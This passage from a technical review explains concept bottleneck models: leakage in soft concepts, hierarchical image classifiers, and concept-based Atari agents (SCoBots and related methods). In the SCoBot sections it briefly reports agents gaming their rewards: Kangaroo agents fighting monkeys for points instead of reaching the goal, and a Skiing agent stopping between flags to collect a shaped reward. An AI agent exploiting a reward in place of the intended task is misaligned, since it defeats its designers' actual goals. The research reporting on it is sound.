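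The main criticisms of leakage are that it spoils interventions, makes a model uninterpretable, and lets models rely on accidental patterns in the data. The experiment shows that corrections can work in a model with a great deal of leakage, which refutes the strongest form of the first criticism.

On the second, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics rarely define interpretability, that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. The last point confuses why a bird is a cardinal with why the model answered "cardinal." The 22 concepts may not fully explain the first, but they do fully explain the second if the model uses only those concepts in hard form, even when its answer is wrong. The hybrid's extra 26 percentage points come from information outside the 22 concepts, so a birdwatcher can't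 explain them by reading the concepts.

If the extra information is in separate, unlabelled values, "red wing" can keep its meaning, and the user at least knows that something else contributed to the answer. But if the "red wing" value itself contains the extra information, as with the cardinal and the tanager, the explanation "cardinal, because of the red wing" is false.

Espinosa Zarlenga sets the third charge aside as a legitimate concern about neural networks in general. That is reasonable for dividing up research, but a clinic still has to deal with the problem. An unlabelled value that tracked the make of the x-ray machine could raise accuracy at one hospital and lower it at another, and the named concepts might not reveal this.

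Some of the information in a soft value is legitimate. Lockhart and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which all the points of one class lay where nobody could determine the concept, so doubt about the concept was good evidence for that class. Applying a threshold removed the doubt and reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They brought accuracy back up to 95.2% by running the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, applying the threshold to each run and averaging the results. If 60% of the runs give "yes", the value is 0.6. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 50.2%, so the method had preserved the doubt without the leakage. It helped much less on a dataset where the doubtful region was small, reaching 59.5% accuracy compared with 48.6% for a plain threshold.

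### What the remedies cost

Independent training is a third option, alongside thresholds and penalties. It prevents the final component from learning from small differences in the predicted values. The bird experiments allow a rough comparison of all three. The first two rows below use error rates from Koh and colleagues and accuracies from Espinosa Zarlenga. The other rows come from Almudévar and colleagues, who used 12 of 27 groups of attributes as concepts.

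| Remedy | Concepts | Accuracy of a model with leakage | Accuracy with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 112 | 80.1% (joint) | 76.0% |
| Independent training | 22 | 73.3% (hybrid) | 47.6% |
| Hard concepts, each predicted in light of the others | 12 groups | 77.6% (ordinary bottleneck) | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 12 groups | 77.6% (ordinary bottleneck) | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 12 groups | 77.6% (ordinary bottleneck) | 73.5% |

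The models differ from row to row, so accuracy is best compared within a row. Independent training lowered accuracy by about 4 points with the full list of concepts and about 26 with the short list of 22. The full list gives each species its own set of attributes, so in principle it is enough to identify any bird. The 4-point loss therefore probably reflects errors in predicting the attributes. With the short list, much of the loss comes from information that the list never contained. The weak penalty did not lower accuracy on the birds, but it removed very little of the hidden information.

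Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy with soft and hard values, and treating a big difference as a sign that experts should replace or refine the concepts. In the opening example, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% because "red wing" was the wrong concept for telling the two birds apart. If the expert adds "crest", the model can use hard values and still identify both birds, though someone has to label the crest in every training photograph.

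## Image classifiers with several levels of concepts

Adding "crest" to "red wing" lets a model tell cardinals from tanagers, but a flat list of concepts grows long when it has to separate hundreds of classes. It also puts "has feathers" on the same level as "has a yellow stripe above the eye". With a hierarchy, a model could use fewer concepts at a time and could be partly right, for example by recognising a dog but choosing the wrong breed. Two systems from 2026 try this. One gives each image a general and a specific label, and the other sends each image down a decision tree.

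### A general label and a specific one

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, call their two-level system HIL-CBM. It handles a photograph of a Tibetan mastiff as follows:

1. A pretrained image network turns the photograph into numerical features.
2. One layer converts the features into scores for general concepts, such as having four legs. Another converts the same features into scores for specific concepts, such as the colour of the coat.
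3. One classifier predicts "dog" from the general scores, and another predicts "Tibetan mastiff" from the specific ones.

The language model GPT-4 wrote the general concepts, and the specific ones came from an earlier system that had also used a language model. CLIP, a vision-language model, replaced human labellers, so each concept's scores had to follow CLIP's scores for the same phrase. Two more terms in the training objective link the levels. One favours responses to the same image regions in both concept layers, and the other penalises pairs of labels that don't belong together, such as "golden retriever" and "cat".

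HIL-CBM's general and specific classifiers run side by side, and neither uses the other's output. The model therefore does not first identify a bird and then use its soft grey back to identify a chickadee, which is the order of explanation that Xie and colleagues say people find natural. The two labels can also contradict each other. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the specific label fell within the predicted general class for 84.4% of images, compared with 80.8% without the penalty for mismatched labels.

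The table gives accuracy on specific labels, except in the last column. Both concept models let each class draw on only a few concepts.

| Images | Specific and general classes | Flat bottleneck | HIL-CBM | Network without concepts | HIL-CBM, general label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 and 20 | 65.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 and 70 | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 83.1% |
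| Places365 (scenes) | 365 and 9 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 and 61 | 72.0% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 81.5% |

HIL-CBM beat the flat bottleneck on all four datasets and came within 1.4 points of the network without concepts. The improvement seems to come from training the levels to agree, because without the two extra training terms, HIL-CBM did only about as well as the flat model on birds and ImageNet. Giving the flat model as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy by less than 0.2 points on those two datasets, so the larger number of concepts doesn't explain the gain.

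On ImageNet, the general classifier identified the correct group 81.5% of the time. Looking up the group that the predicted specific label belonged to would have been correct 87.8% of the time, so the general classifier's value has to lie in explanation and correction.

A second level could help most with correction. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a dog but doesn't know the breed can correct the general label and restrict the specific classifier to dogs. An average ImageNet group has about 16 classes, so this rules out most wrong answers. In another example, the model recognised the right general class but called a bell tower a church because of the concept "a bell". Xie and colleagues fixed this by reducing that concept's weight for "church" and raising it for "bell tower". Unlike an intervention, this edit changes the model's answers for every later image with a bell. Xie and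 colleagues give examples of corrections but don't measure how often they work.

They also asked 50 people to rate explanations of 35 ImageNet predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for helping people understand the prediction, compared with 2.85 for the flat model, and 3.38 for accuracy, compared with 2.84. The raters couldn't see what had produced each prediction, so their scores measure how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful they were.

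### A decision tree with a bottleneck at every branch

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) replace the single concept layer with a tree. To build it, they average CLIP's numerical descriptions of the images in each class, then repeatedly merge the most similar classes and groups until one group remains. They then prune the weakest divisions. Language models name the remaining groups and propose concepts, and a statistical procedure keeps the most informative concepts for each branching point.

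At each node, the model scores the image against that node's concepts only and converts the scores into a probability for each branch. It multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class, applies a learned adjustment for that class and chooses the class with the highest result. For a photograph of a painted bunting, it took this path:

| Branch | Probability | Concepts with the highest scores |
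|---|---|---|
| Songbirds and passerines | 100.00% | vocal sac, wing feather pattern, bright chestnut throat |
| Colourful and varied perching birds | 98.99% | large stout bill, glossy black back feathers, glossy black wings and back |
| Painted bunting | 99.97% | iridescent green wing coverts, iridescent golden-green wing coverts |

The product is 98.96%, and the answer is correct. The sequence of groups also makes sense, but the concepts given as reasons do not. None of them describes the blue head and red breast of the bird in the photograph. Painted buntings have greenish backs, not black ones, and vocal sacs are found in frogs, not birds.

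The path can still show where a prediction became doubtful. When the model confused a parking meter and a reel, it had given 69% to "everyday objects and apparel" and 31% to "structures and vehicles" at one node. A flat model has no intermediate nodes for a user to inspect. But the concepts at that node included "tactical utility belt", so they didn't explain the doubt. Wang and Paschke examined several cases like these but did not test the explanations on people.

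Concepts off the winning path can also affect the answer. Suppose the first node gives "animal" 55% and "vehicle" 45%. If the best animal gets 50% within its branch and the best vehicle gets 90%, their products are 27.5% and 40.5%, and the model answers with the vehicle. The vehicle wins partly because concepts in the animal branch, which are not on the path to the vehicle, split that branch's probability among several animals. When each branch on the path has a probability close to 100%, as for the painted bunting, concepts off the path have very little effect on the answer.

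### Can a tree work with meaningless concepts?

Wang and Paschke argue that a tree limits leakage, which the previous section described as hidden information in concept values. They test this by replacing real concepts with random ones, much as Tapli and colleagues did.

CLIP describes each image with d values, where d is 512 here. Each concept's score is a weighted sum of those values, so 512 independent random weightings give 512 equations in 512 unknowns, enough to recover the whole description. A flat model with on the order of d random concepts can therefore separate the classes as well as a classifier that uses the description directly. In a tree, each node uses only its own concepts, so each of the m nodes needs on the order of d concepts, and the whole tree needs on the order of m × d. A tree with four nodes therefore needs about 2,048 random concepts instead of 512.

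Wang and Paschke support this with an informal argument and with experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With 64 phrases made of random dictionary words, a flat model reached 89.8% accuracy and a four-node tree 76.0%. With 512 phrases, the flat model reached 92.6% and the tree 90.4%, even though the tree had only a quarter of the 2,048 phrases. The formula gives the number of phrases needed to keep classes fully separable at every node, but a model can be right most of the time with far fewer.

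The next table compares real concepts with random phrases. The flat model and the tree use the same number of concepts, and the direct classifier uses CLIP's description without any concepts. CLIP stayed fixed throughout, so the comparison doesn't include a network trained end to end on each task.

| Images | Direct classifier | Flat, real | Flat, random | Tree, real | Tree, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
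| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 90.9% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 71.0% | 68.5% | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 95.0% | 84.6% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| CUB | 71.7% | 65.1% | 52.2% | 65.7% | 47.1% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 75.3% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 64.9% |

With real concepts, the tree is about as accurate as the flat model, and both are 3 to 10 points less accurate than the direct classifier on most of these datasets. The concepts cause this loss rather than the tree, since accuracy was within 0.3 points of the direct classifier on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset when Wang and Paschke kept a tree but used CLIP's description directly at its nodes.

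The tree's clearest advantage is that each class depends on fewer concepts, about 7 instead of 58 on CIFAR-10. When both models were limited to five concepts per class, the tree reached 90.7% accuracy and the flat model 85.9%. On the bird images, though, the tree still used an average of 109 concepts per species, too many for anyone to read.

Wang and Paschke measure how much a model relies on the meaning of its concepts by calculating the relative gain in accuracy when real concepts replace random phrases. On CIFAR-10, the tree's accuracy rises from 76.46% to 91.59%, a relative gain of 19.8%, compared with 1.9% for the flat model. The gains differ almost entirely because the tree does worse than the flat model with random phrases, since the two are almost equally accurate with real concepts. The tree relies less on meaning when there are many concepts. On ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts and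 five nodes, it lost only 3.3 points when random phrases replaced the real concepts.

So a tree makes meaningless concepts less useful, at least when there are few concepts. But the argument doesn't limit what information a real concept's value can encode. For example, a node with a concept called "red wing" could still give cardinals 0.8 and tanagers 0.6.

### If "school" is active, "building" must be

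In a hierarchy of kinds, a model that detects a school should also detect a building. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this hierarchical consistency and define it as:

consistency = 1 − (active child concepts whose parent is inactive) / (active child concepts)

If 100 child concepts are active across a set of images and 8 of them lack an active parent, consistency is 1 − 8/100 = 0.92. A model could score 1 by activating every concept on every image, so Uyterlinde and colleagues compare models with the same average number of active concepts. The measure doesn't check whether a concept is correct, so a model that detects both a school and a building in a photograph of a forest still scores 1.

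Their models use hyperbolic space, in which volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. A pretrained vision-language model places general phrases near the centre and specific ones farther out. Each phrase has a cone that opens outwards, and the cone is wider for general phrases. A concept's value depends on how well the image fits inside its cone:

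value = max(0, η − φ/ω)

Here φ is the image's angle from the axis of the cone, ω is half the cone's width, and η sets how lenient the test is. If η is 1.2 and "building" has a half-width of 40 degrees, an image 30 degrees from the axis scores 1.2 − 30/40 = 0.45, so the concept is active. An image at 50 degrees scores 0, because 50/40 is more than 1.2. If this image is inside the cone for "school", the model classifies it as a school but not as a building.

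The concept values are often inconsistent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe them as consistent "by construction". On SUN397, a collection of scenes, consistency was 0.84 at the most lenient setting and 0.17 at the strictest, compared with 0.63 and 0.08 for a flat model. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.75 and 0.33, compared with 0.59 and 0.16. Adding the cones nearly doubled consistency when the researchers kept the same image network. Still, a rule like the one from Simard and colleagues, that "Tennis" implies "Sport", would give perfect consistency for any pair of concepts that someone had written down.

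The cones improved accuracy most when the model could use few concepts. On ImageNet, with about ten concepts per class, the model with cones reached 34.6% accuracy and a flat model on the same image network reached 15.5%. With no limit on concepts, they reached 58.1% and 57.9%, and a direct classifier reached 65.4%.

Cones also let a user change many concepts with one correction. If a user switches off "animal", the system also switches off "dog" and every other concept inside the "animal" cone. In simulated corrections of wrong predictions, this produced the right answer for 19% more images than the flat model did.

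### Where the hierarchy comes from

Uyterlinde and colleagues also tried passing corrections down through WordNet, a hand-built database of English words and their relations. This made no measurable difference, because WordNet contained only 101 of their 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 and 618 of their 1,935 for SUN397. A general taxonomy includes "dog" and "animal" but few of the descriptive phrases these models use. They add that kinds matter less for telling similar birds apart, which depends on details such as a spotted wing.

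Wang and Paschke avoid this problem by grouping classes according to how similar their images look. But accuracy is a poor measure of whether the resulting tree makes sense. A random tree lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, though by 5.4 points on the bird images.

Formal concept analysis is a mathematical method that computes a hierarchy from a table of classes and their attributes. Suppose an expert records that cardinals have red wings and a crest, summer tanagers have red wings, and blue jays have a crest. The method pairs each set of classes with all the attributes they share, and keeps a pair only if no other class has all those attributes:

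- cardinal, tanager: red wing
- cardinal, blue jay: crest
- cardinal: red wing, crest

The top pair contains all three birds and no attributes. The cardinal belongs under both "red wing" and "crest", so the result is a lattice, not a tree with one path per class. The tanager has no entry of its own because cardinals have every listed attribute that tanagers have. An expert who saw this would know she needs another attribute.

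Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, built such lattices in under a minute for each of three datasets. They trained the earlier stages of a network on the general levels of the lattice and the later stages on the specific levels. Compared with an ordinary concept bottleneck, this raised accuracy from 88.3% to 91.9% on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and from 90.4% to 92.1% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs.

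They also asked GPT-4 to build a hierarchy from the same tables, and it gave almost the same accuracy. To compare leakage, they switched off a random 1% of the attributes and measured accuracy again:

| Images | Attributes written by | Lattice | GPT-4's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | Language model | 91.9% → 60.6% | 91.5% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Language model | 79.5% → 51.1% | 80.4% → 76.2% |
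| AwA2 | Experts | 92.1% → 91.5% | 92.7% → 92.3% |

Vemuri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's version leaks, because its accuracy barely falls when attributes are removed. Its accuracy could also hold up because the remaining attributes carry the same information, as "whiskers" and "fur" both indicate a mammal. The lattice model's 31-point drop after losing 1% of the attributes could also mean that it is fragile. The random-phrase test has a similar weakness, because it also uses a change in accuracy to judge how a model uses its concepts. The two hierarchies gave almost identical results on the expert-annotated animals, so the evidence for the lattice comes from attributes that a language model wrote.

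*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* puts the hierarchy among the concepts instead of the classes, by adding descriptive attributes to the things visible in an image. All these designs fix the structure before training. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, let it emerge. They feed CLIP's concept scores into eight nodes, each of which combines single concepts with pairs. For example, a node might compute:

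0.5 × ear + 0.3 × min(ear, muzzle) + 0.2 × max(muzzle, torso)

The minimum is high only if both concepts have high scores, and the maximum is high if either one does. With scores of 0.8 for ear, 0.6 for muzzle and 0.2 for torso, the node's value is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.70. Each concept's share of the node is its own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to, which gives ear 0.65, muzzle 0.25 and torso 0.10. The weights always add up to 1, so one concept's share can grow only if another's shrinks. During training, one concept's share quickly becomes large, the shares of related concepts then grow, and the rest fall towards zero.

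For photographs of cats, dogs and cars, one node grouped ear, muzzle and torso, while another grouped bodywork, licence plate and engine. Nobody named these groups in advance, so a person has to interpret them afterwards. Eight nodes were also far too few for classifying 200 bird species. Accuracy was 34%, about the same as the best rival method with eight nodes.

A user can remove a concept from every node without retraining. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where most training photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land. Removing the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 46.5% to 68.3%, though the result varied widely between runs. This is a good use of expert knowledge, because a birdwatcher can tell which concepts describe the bird and which, such as a bamboo forest, describe the background.

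### Concepts that no expert wrote or labelled

Most of these hierarchies did not come from subject-matter experts. GPT-4 sorted the birds, scenes and ImageNet classes for HIL-CBM, and Wang and Paschke derived their trees from similarity between images. The main exceptions are the 20 general classes included in CIFAR-100 and the expert-supplied attributes for AwA2. In most of these systems, CLIP, rather than a person, also determines whether a concept is present.

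CLIP is an unreliable labeller. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that its scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise and fall together, so "tail" is active even on photographs that show only a cat's face. They cite earlier work in which concepts suggested by the scene but absent from it scored about as high as concepts that were present. Wang and Paschke report that "child-sized cleaning tool" was among the top concepts for a photograph of a clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, and suspect that the word "clean" caused the error.

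This weakens the promise of machine teaching, because the expert receives a machine-generated structure. It uses words she knows, but their meanings may differ from hers. Her job is then to review the structure, as Wang and Paschke recommend for specialised fields that CLIP covers poorly.

Reviewing the structure should not take long. An ornithologist checking GPT-4's bird groups has 200 species to place in 70 categories and needs no photographs. Checking a concept such as "green wing coverts" is harder because it requires labelled photographs. Debole and colleagues, whom Kazmierczak and colleagues cite, have proposed refining machine-labelled concepts with a small number of annotations. The papers on the five systems described here do not measure how many expert labels that would take.

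## Game-playing agents that decide from named objects and relations

Concepts in a simple video game can be much more exact than "green wing coverts". A program can use the positions of the ball and the paddle to calculate that the ball is 30 pixels higher. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used such concepts to build agents for Atari games, called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Like the knee model, a SCoBot acts only on named concepts, but it has two layers of them, first objects and then relations between objects.

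### One frame of Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite edges of the screen to return a ball. The agent's score is its points minus the enemy's, from −21 to 21. A SCoBot handles a frame in three stages (the positions here are invented):

1. Extract objects. The agent receives a list of objects with their kind, size, colour, and current and previous positions. Counting pixels down from the top, its own paddle is at height 110, the ball at 80 and the enemy's paddle at 82. The ball was at 81 one step ago and is coming towards the agent.
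2. Compute relations. Fixed formulas turn the list into distances, speeds and similar quantities. The ball is 110 − 80 = 30 pixels above the agent's paddle, and the enemy's paddle is 110 − 82 = 28 pixels above it.
3. Choose an action. A decision tree works through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is more than 10 pixels above the paddle, and arrives at "up".

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms train neural networks more easily than they train decision trees, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small network on the relations, then used the VIPER algorithm to fit a tree that imitates it. When the tree plays the game, its questions faithfully explain its moves, but they would explain the original network only as a post-hoc imitation.

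Removing the relations hurt the trees in six of nine games but noticeably affected the networks in only one, because a network can compute the distances from the objects' positions. Each test in a tree compares one number with a threshold. If the tree has the distance between the ball and the paddle, it can check whether the ball is above the paddle in one test. With only the two heights, it needs a long series of tests to cover different paddle positions. The formulas also prevent one kind of leakage, because the "distance" value isn't trained to improve the score and so can't come to encode other information, as the "red wing" value did.

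### The fault behind a good Pong score

SCoBots that received no expert guidance averaged 17.2 points in Pong, compared with 14.6 for a human player, so the researchers could not see a problem from the score. When they followed the tests in the decision tree, they found that it relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

They then found that the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball had a 99.6% correlation over 100,000 frames of random play, because the game makes the paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In the frame above, the enemy's paddle is 28 pixels higher than the agent's and the ball is 30 pixels higher, so following either one gives "up". The enemy may even have been easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

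Two altered versions of the game separate these cues. In one, the enemy is invisible but still plays. In the other, the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. If it stops below the approaching ball, an agent that follows the enemy moves its paddle down, away from the ball.

When the enemy was invisible, both the unguided SCoBots and the deep agents, which are end-to-end networks that work from pixels, dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agents had been using the enemy's paddle to place their own. Maps of the image regions that influenced them had not revealed this. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play.

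Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBots by removing the enemy from the list of objects and training them without it. The new agents averaged 17.5 points and could also play against the invisible enemy. They won by hitting steep shots that the enemy had trouble catching, which doesn't require knowing where the enemy is.

By reading the tree, the researchers found a fault that the score did not show, but they needed the altered game to prove it. Someone who thought of hiding the enemy could have found the same fault in a deep agent that used no concepts. The tree helped because the researchers could see from it what to hide, and they could then easily remove it from the object list.

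### Rewards stated in concepts

An expert can also correct a SCoBot by adding rewards based on its concepts. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and fight. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level every time. Their code rewards moving right on some floors, left on the others and upwards throughout. This nearly tells the agent the route, so the result shows that the agent can follow good guidance but doesn't show that it worked out the purpose of the game.

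In Skiing, the agent loses points for every moment on the slope and finds out only at the end how many gates it passed through. The researchers first added a reward based on its distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers fixed this by also rewarding speed. A reward stated in readable concepts can still produce behaviour its author didn't want, like that of the robot arm that threw its block.

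A similar reward made Pong easier to learn. An agent moving at random needed about 2,230 steps on average to win a point. Rewarding it for keeping its paddle level with the ball reduced this to about 820. Agents trained with this reward did not rely on the enemy either, so the expert had a second way to correct that reliance.

### Scores game by game

The table gives average scores after training on 20 million frames. "Guided" agents had a shorter list of concepts and, in some games, extra rewards. The scores include only the games' own points.

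| Game | Unguided SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
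| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

The guided version of SCoBots lost clearly to deep agents at Boxing, and both versions lost narrowly at Freeway, so Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that SCoBots at least match deep agents on every game. They also report that guidance brought the agents to human level in Skiing, but the score in their table is only about 83% of the way from random play (−17,098) to the human score.

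Guidance can also lower performance. For Boxing, the researchers removed previous positions, speed and velocity from the concepts, so the agent could no longer tell how its opponent was moving. This probably explains much of the drop in score from 97.1 to 69.0.

The deep agents were also weaker than they could have been. On an older version of the games, which doesn't repeat actions at random, the team's own deep agents scored 10,433 at Asterix and 13,297 at Kangaroo. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a deep agent on the newer version for ten times as many frames, and it scored 8,588 at Asterix and 13,525 at Kangaroo. SCoBots may learn faster in these two games, but the 2024 comparison doesn't show that they end up playing better.

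SCoBots had to learn only which action to take, while the deep agents also had to learn to interpret the screen. A program called OCAtari read the objects and their positions from the emulator's memory for SCoBots, and the researchers wrote the relation formulas, chose which concepts to remove and designed the extra rewards. To test less reliable input, the researchers hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels. The networks that used relations learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, but this test did not cover the trees.

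### Easier games that agents play worse

Blüml and colleagues extended the idea of the altered Pong game to many other games. More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and an altered version, usually an easier one. People improved on 13 of the 15.

Deep agents mostly got worse. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced one agent's score from 31 to about 8. The agent that had scored 13,525 at Kangaroo scored 0 after the monkeys and coconuts were removed, although it could have walked safely to the joey. In the version of Pong where the enemy stops moving, the same agent's score fell from 18 to −15. Another deep agent, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so end-to-end learning doesn't always make an agent depend so strongly on the enemy.

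SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Changing an object's colour hardly affected them, but they still failed on many of the changes to gameplay. A readable policy can still depend on accidental regularities as much as an opaque one, so someone has to read it and correct it.

### Finding the objects in the pixels

Delfosse's group next replaced the emulator's object list with a learned one. In Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, a network learns to locate objects without labels by reconstructing game images, using information about what moved. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into kinds, and a tracker links them from one frame to the next. "End-to-end" here means from pixels to actions, although the stages learn separately rather than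 together, as the term usually implies.

For the readable policy, Grandien and colleagues used a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. The table gives the settings that worked best with learned objects and rules:

| Objects | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the emulator | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| From the emulator | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned from pixels | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
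| Learned from pixels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| None (deep agent) | Network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the fully learned system scored only two points below the deep agent. In Boxing it scored almost 39 points below, mostly because the detector was not accurate enough. The detector did even worse in Skiing, where it often labelled trees as the player, and the researchers did not train an agent on its output.

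The rules were also less readable than intended, because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and rules recommending different actions could apply to the same frame. The system settled these conflicts by majority vote. In Pong, with emulator objects and all the concepts, converting the network to rules reduced the score from 17.4 to 4.8. Shortening the list of concepts made the rules play much better.

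### Fewer labels for each concept

Another approach is to learn the concepts from labelled screens, as in the knee model. But an agent sees millions of screens during training, and the standard method needs concept labels for all of them. Labelling only a batch at the start isn't enough. If the task is to find a key and open a door, an untrained agent will rarely succeed, so the batch would contain few open doors.

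*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. The method keeps a random selection of screens from the current agent's play, because consecutive screens are almost identical. Several concept predictors then predict the concepts in each selected screen, and an annotator labels the screens on which their predictions differ most. After training on these labels, the concept predictor stays fixed while the policy improves. The improved policy reaches new situations, and the cycle repeats.

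| Task | Labelled screens, LICORICE | Labelled screens, standard method | Share of best reward with GPT-4o as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 4 million | Below 25% |
| Key and door | 300 | 4 million | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | Below 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | Below 25% |

With correct labels, both methods achieved nearly 100% of the best reward on all five tasks. Those labels came from source code or the emulator rather than from people, who would make mistakes. Each screen also needs a value for every concept, so labeling 5,000 Pong screens with seven concepts takes 35,000 values. A small team could still provide that many, but not 70 million.

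GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, labelled the simple grid worlds fairly well but got 87% of the concept values wrong in Pong. Some of those values describe motion over several frames, and many have hundreds of possible levels. Newer models may do better.

Ye and colleagues also tested interventions by corrupting the concept values at random and then replacing them with the true ones. The reward rose as they corrected more concepts. In the key-and-door task, correcting only whether the door was open could change the agent's next move. A person would have to correct an agent playing Pong many times a second, so in fast games interventions are better suited to examining an agent than to helping it play.

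### Choosing which concepts matter

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice of concepts from a large set of candidates. The method starts with an agent that has already learned the task and looks for concepts that separate states with different consequences for the agent's actions.

They illustrate this with four cells in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent earns a point for each step it spends in cell 1 or 3, nothing in cell 2 or 4, and can stay or move to a neighbour. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. An agent told only whether its cell number is even can stay in odd cells and leave even ones. This earns 9.5 on average, the best possible. An agent told only whether the number is a multiple of 3 has to do the same thing in cells 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving until it reaches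 cell 3, so it leaves cell 1 when staying would earn more, and averages about 9.1.

To measure the confusion, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward, as in the options framework but for a single action a. The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest difference in Q, for any action, between two states that the concepts can't tell apart. The loss in expected reward from using those concepts is then at most:

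2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. Cells 1 and 2 look the same to the second agent, but staying is worth 10 in cell 1 and 8.1 in cell 2, so ε is 1.9. The formula's upper bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, while the largest actual loss is 0.9. The bound is a reason to prefer concepts with a small ε, but it's too loose to predict how well an agent will play.

In experiments, the method kept a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfect concept values, it beat three simpler selection rules on four of five tasks, including a simulator of insulin dosing, where it led by 44%. It did badly at Pong but recovered there when a network had to predict the concepts. When Raman and colleagues corrected half the concepts during play, their method earned the most reward on all four tasks tested, but it led by only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing.

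This kind of selection would probably not have removed the enemy from Pong. The enemy's height separates "move up" from "move down" almost as well as the ball's does, and the agent that supplies the Q values may rely on the enemy too. A person can reject the enemy's height because she knows the aim is to hit the ball.

### Mazes and missing relations

No selection method helps if the relation an agent needs isn't among the candidates. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of MsPacman, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A ghost 10 pixels away is dangerous in the same corridor but may be harmless behind a wall, so distance alone isn't enough to judge the danger. They suggest adding a representation of the maze and an algorithm that finds paths through it.

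Researchers have tried to rely less on a fixed list of concepts. According to Grandien and colleagues, EXPIL discovers some of the relations it needs, and BlendRL combines readable rules with a neural policy that can act where concepts are missing. *CDE* (2025) uses the outlines of objects as its concepts because these carry over between environments more easily than a hand-written list, although an outline shows only where a ghost is and not whether it can reach the player. CDE treats a vision-language model's output as imperfect training data, so the policy doesn't depend on that output directly.

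Learned relations could also reintroduce leakage. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) raises the question of whether arranging concepts in a graph, instead of a single layer, would cause it. A SCoBot calculates "distance" by subtracting two positions, so anyone can check it. If a network learned a relation called "can reach the player", the relation's value might also encode the ghost's colour or the time left in the level, and the expert would have to test for that.

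## Eye scans and self-driving cars: perception separated from decision

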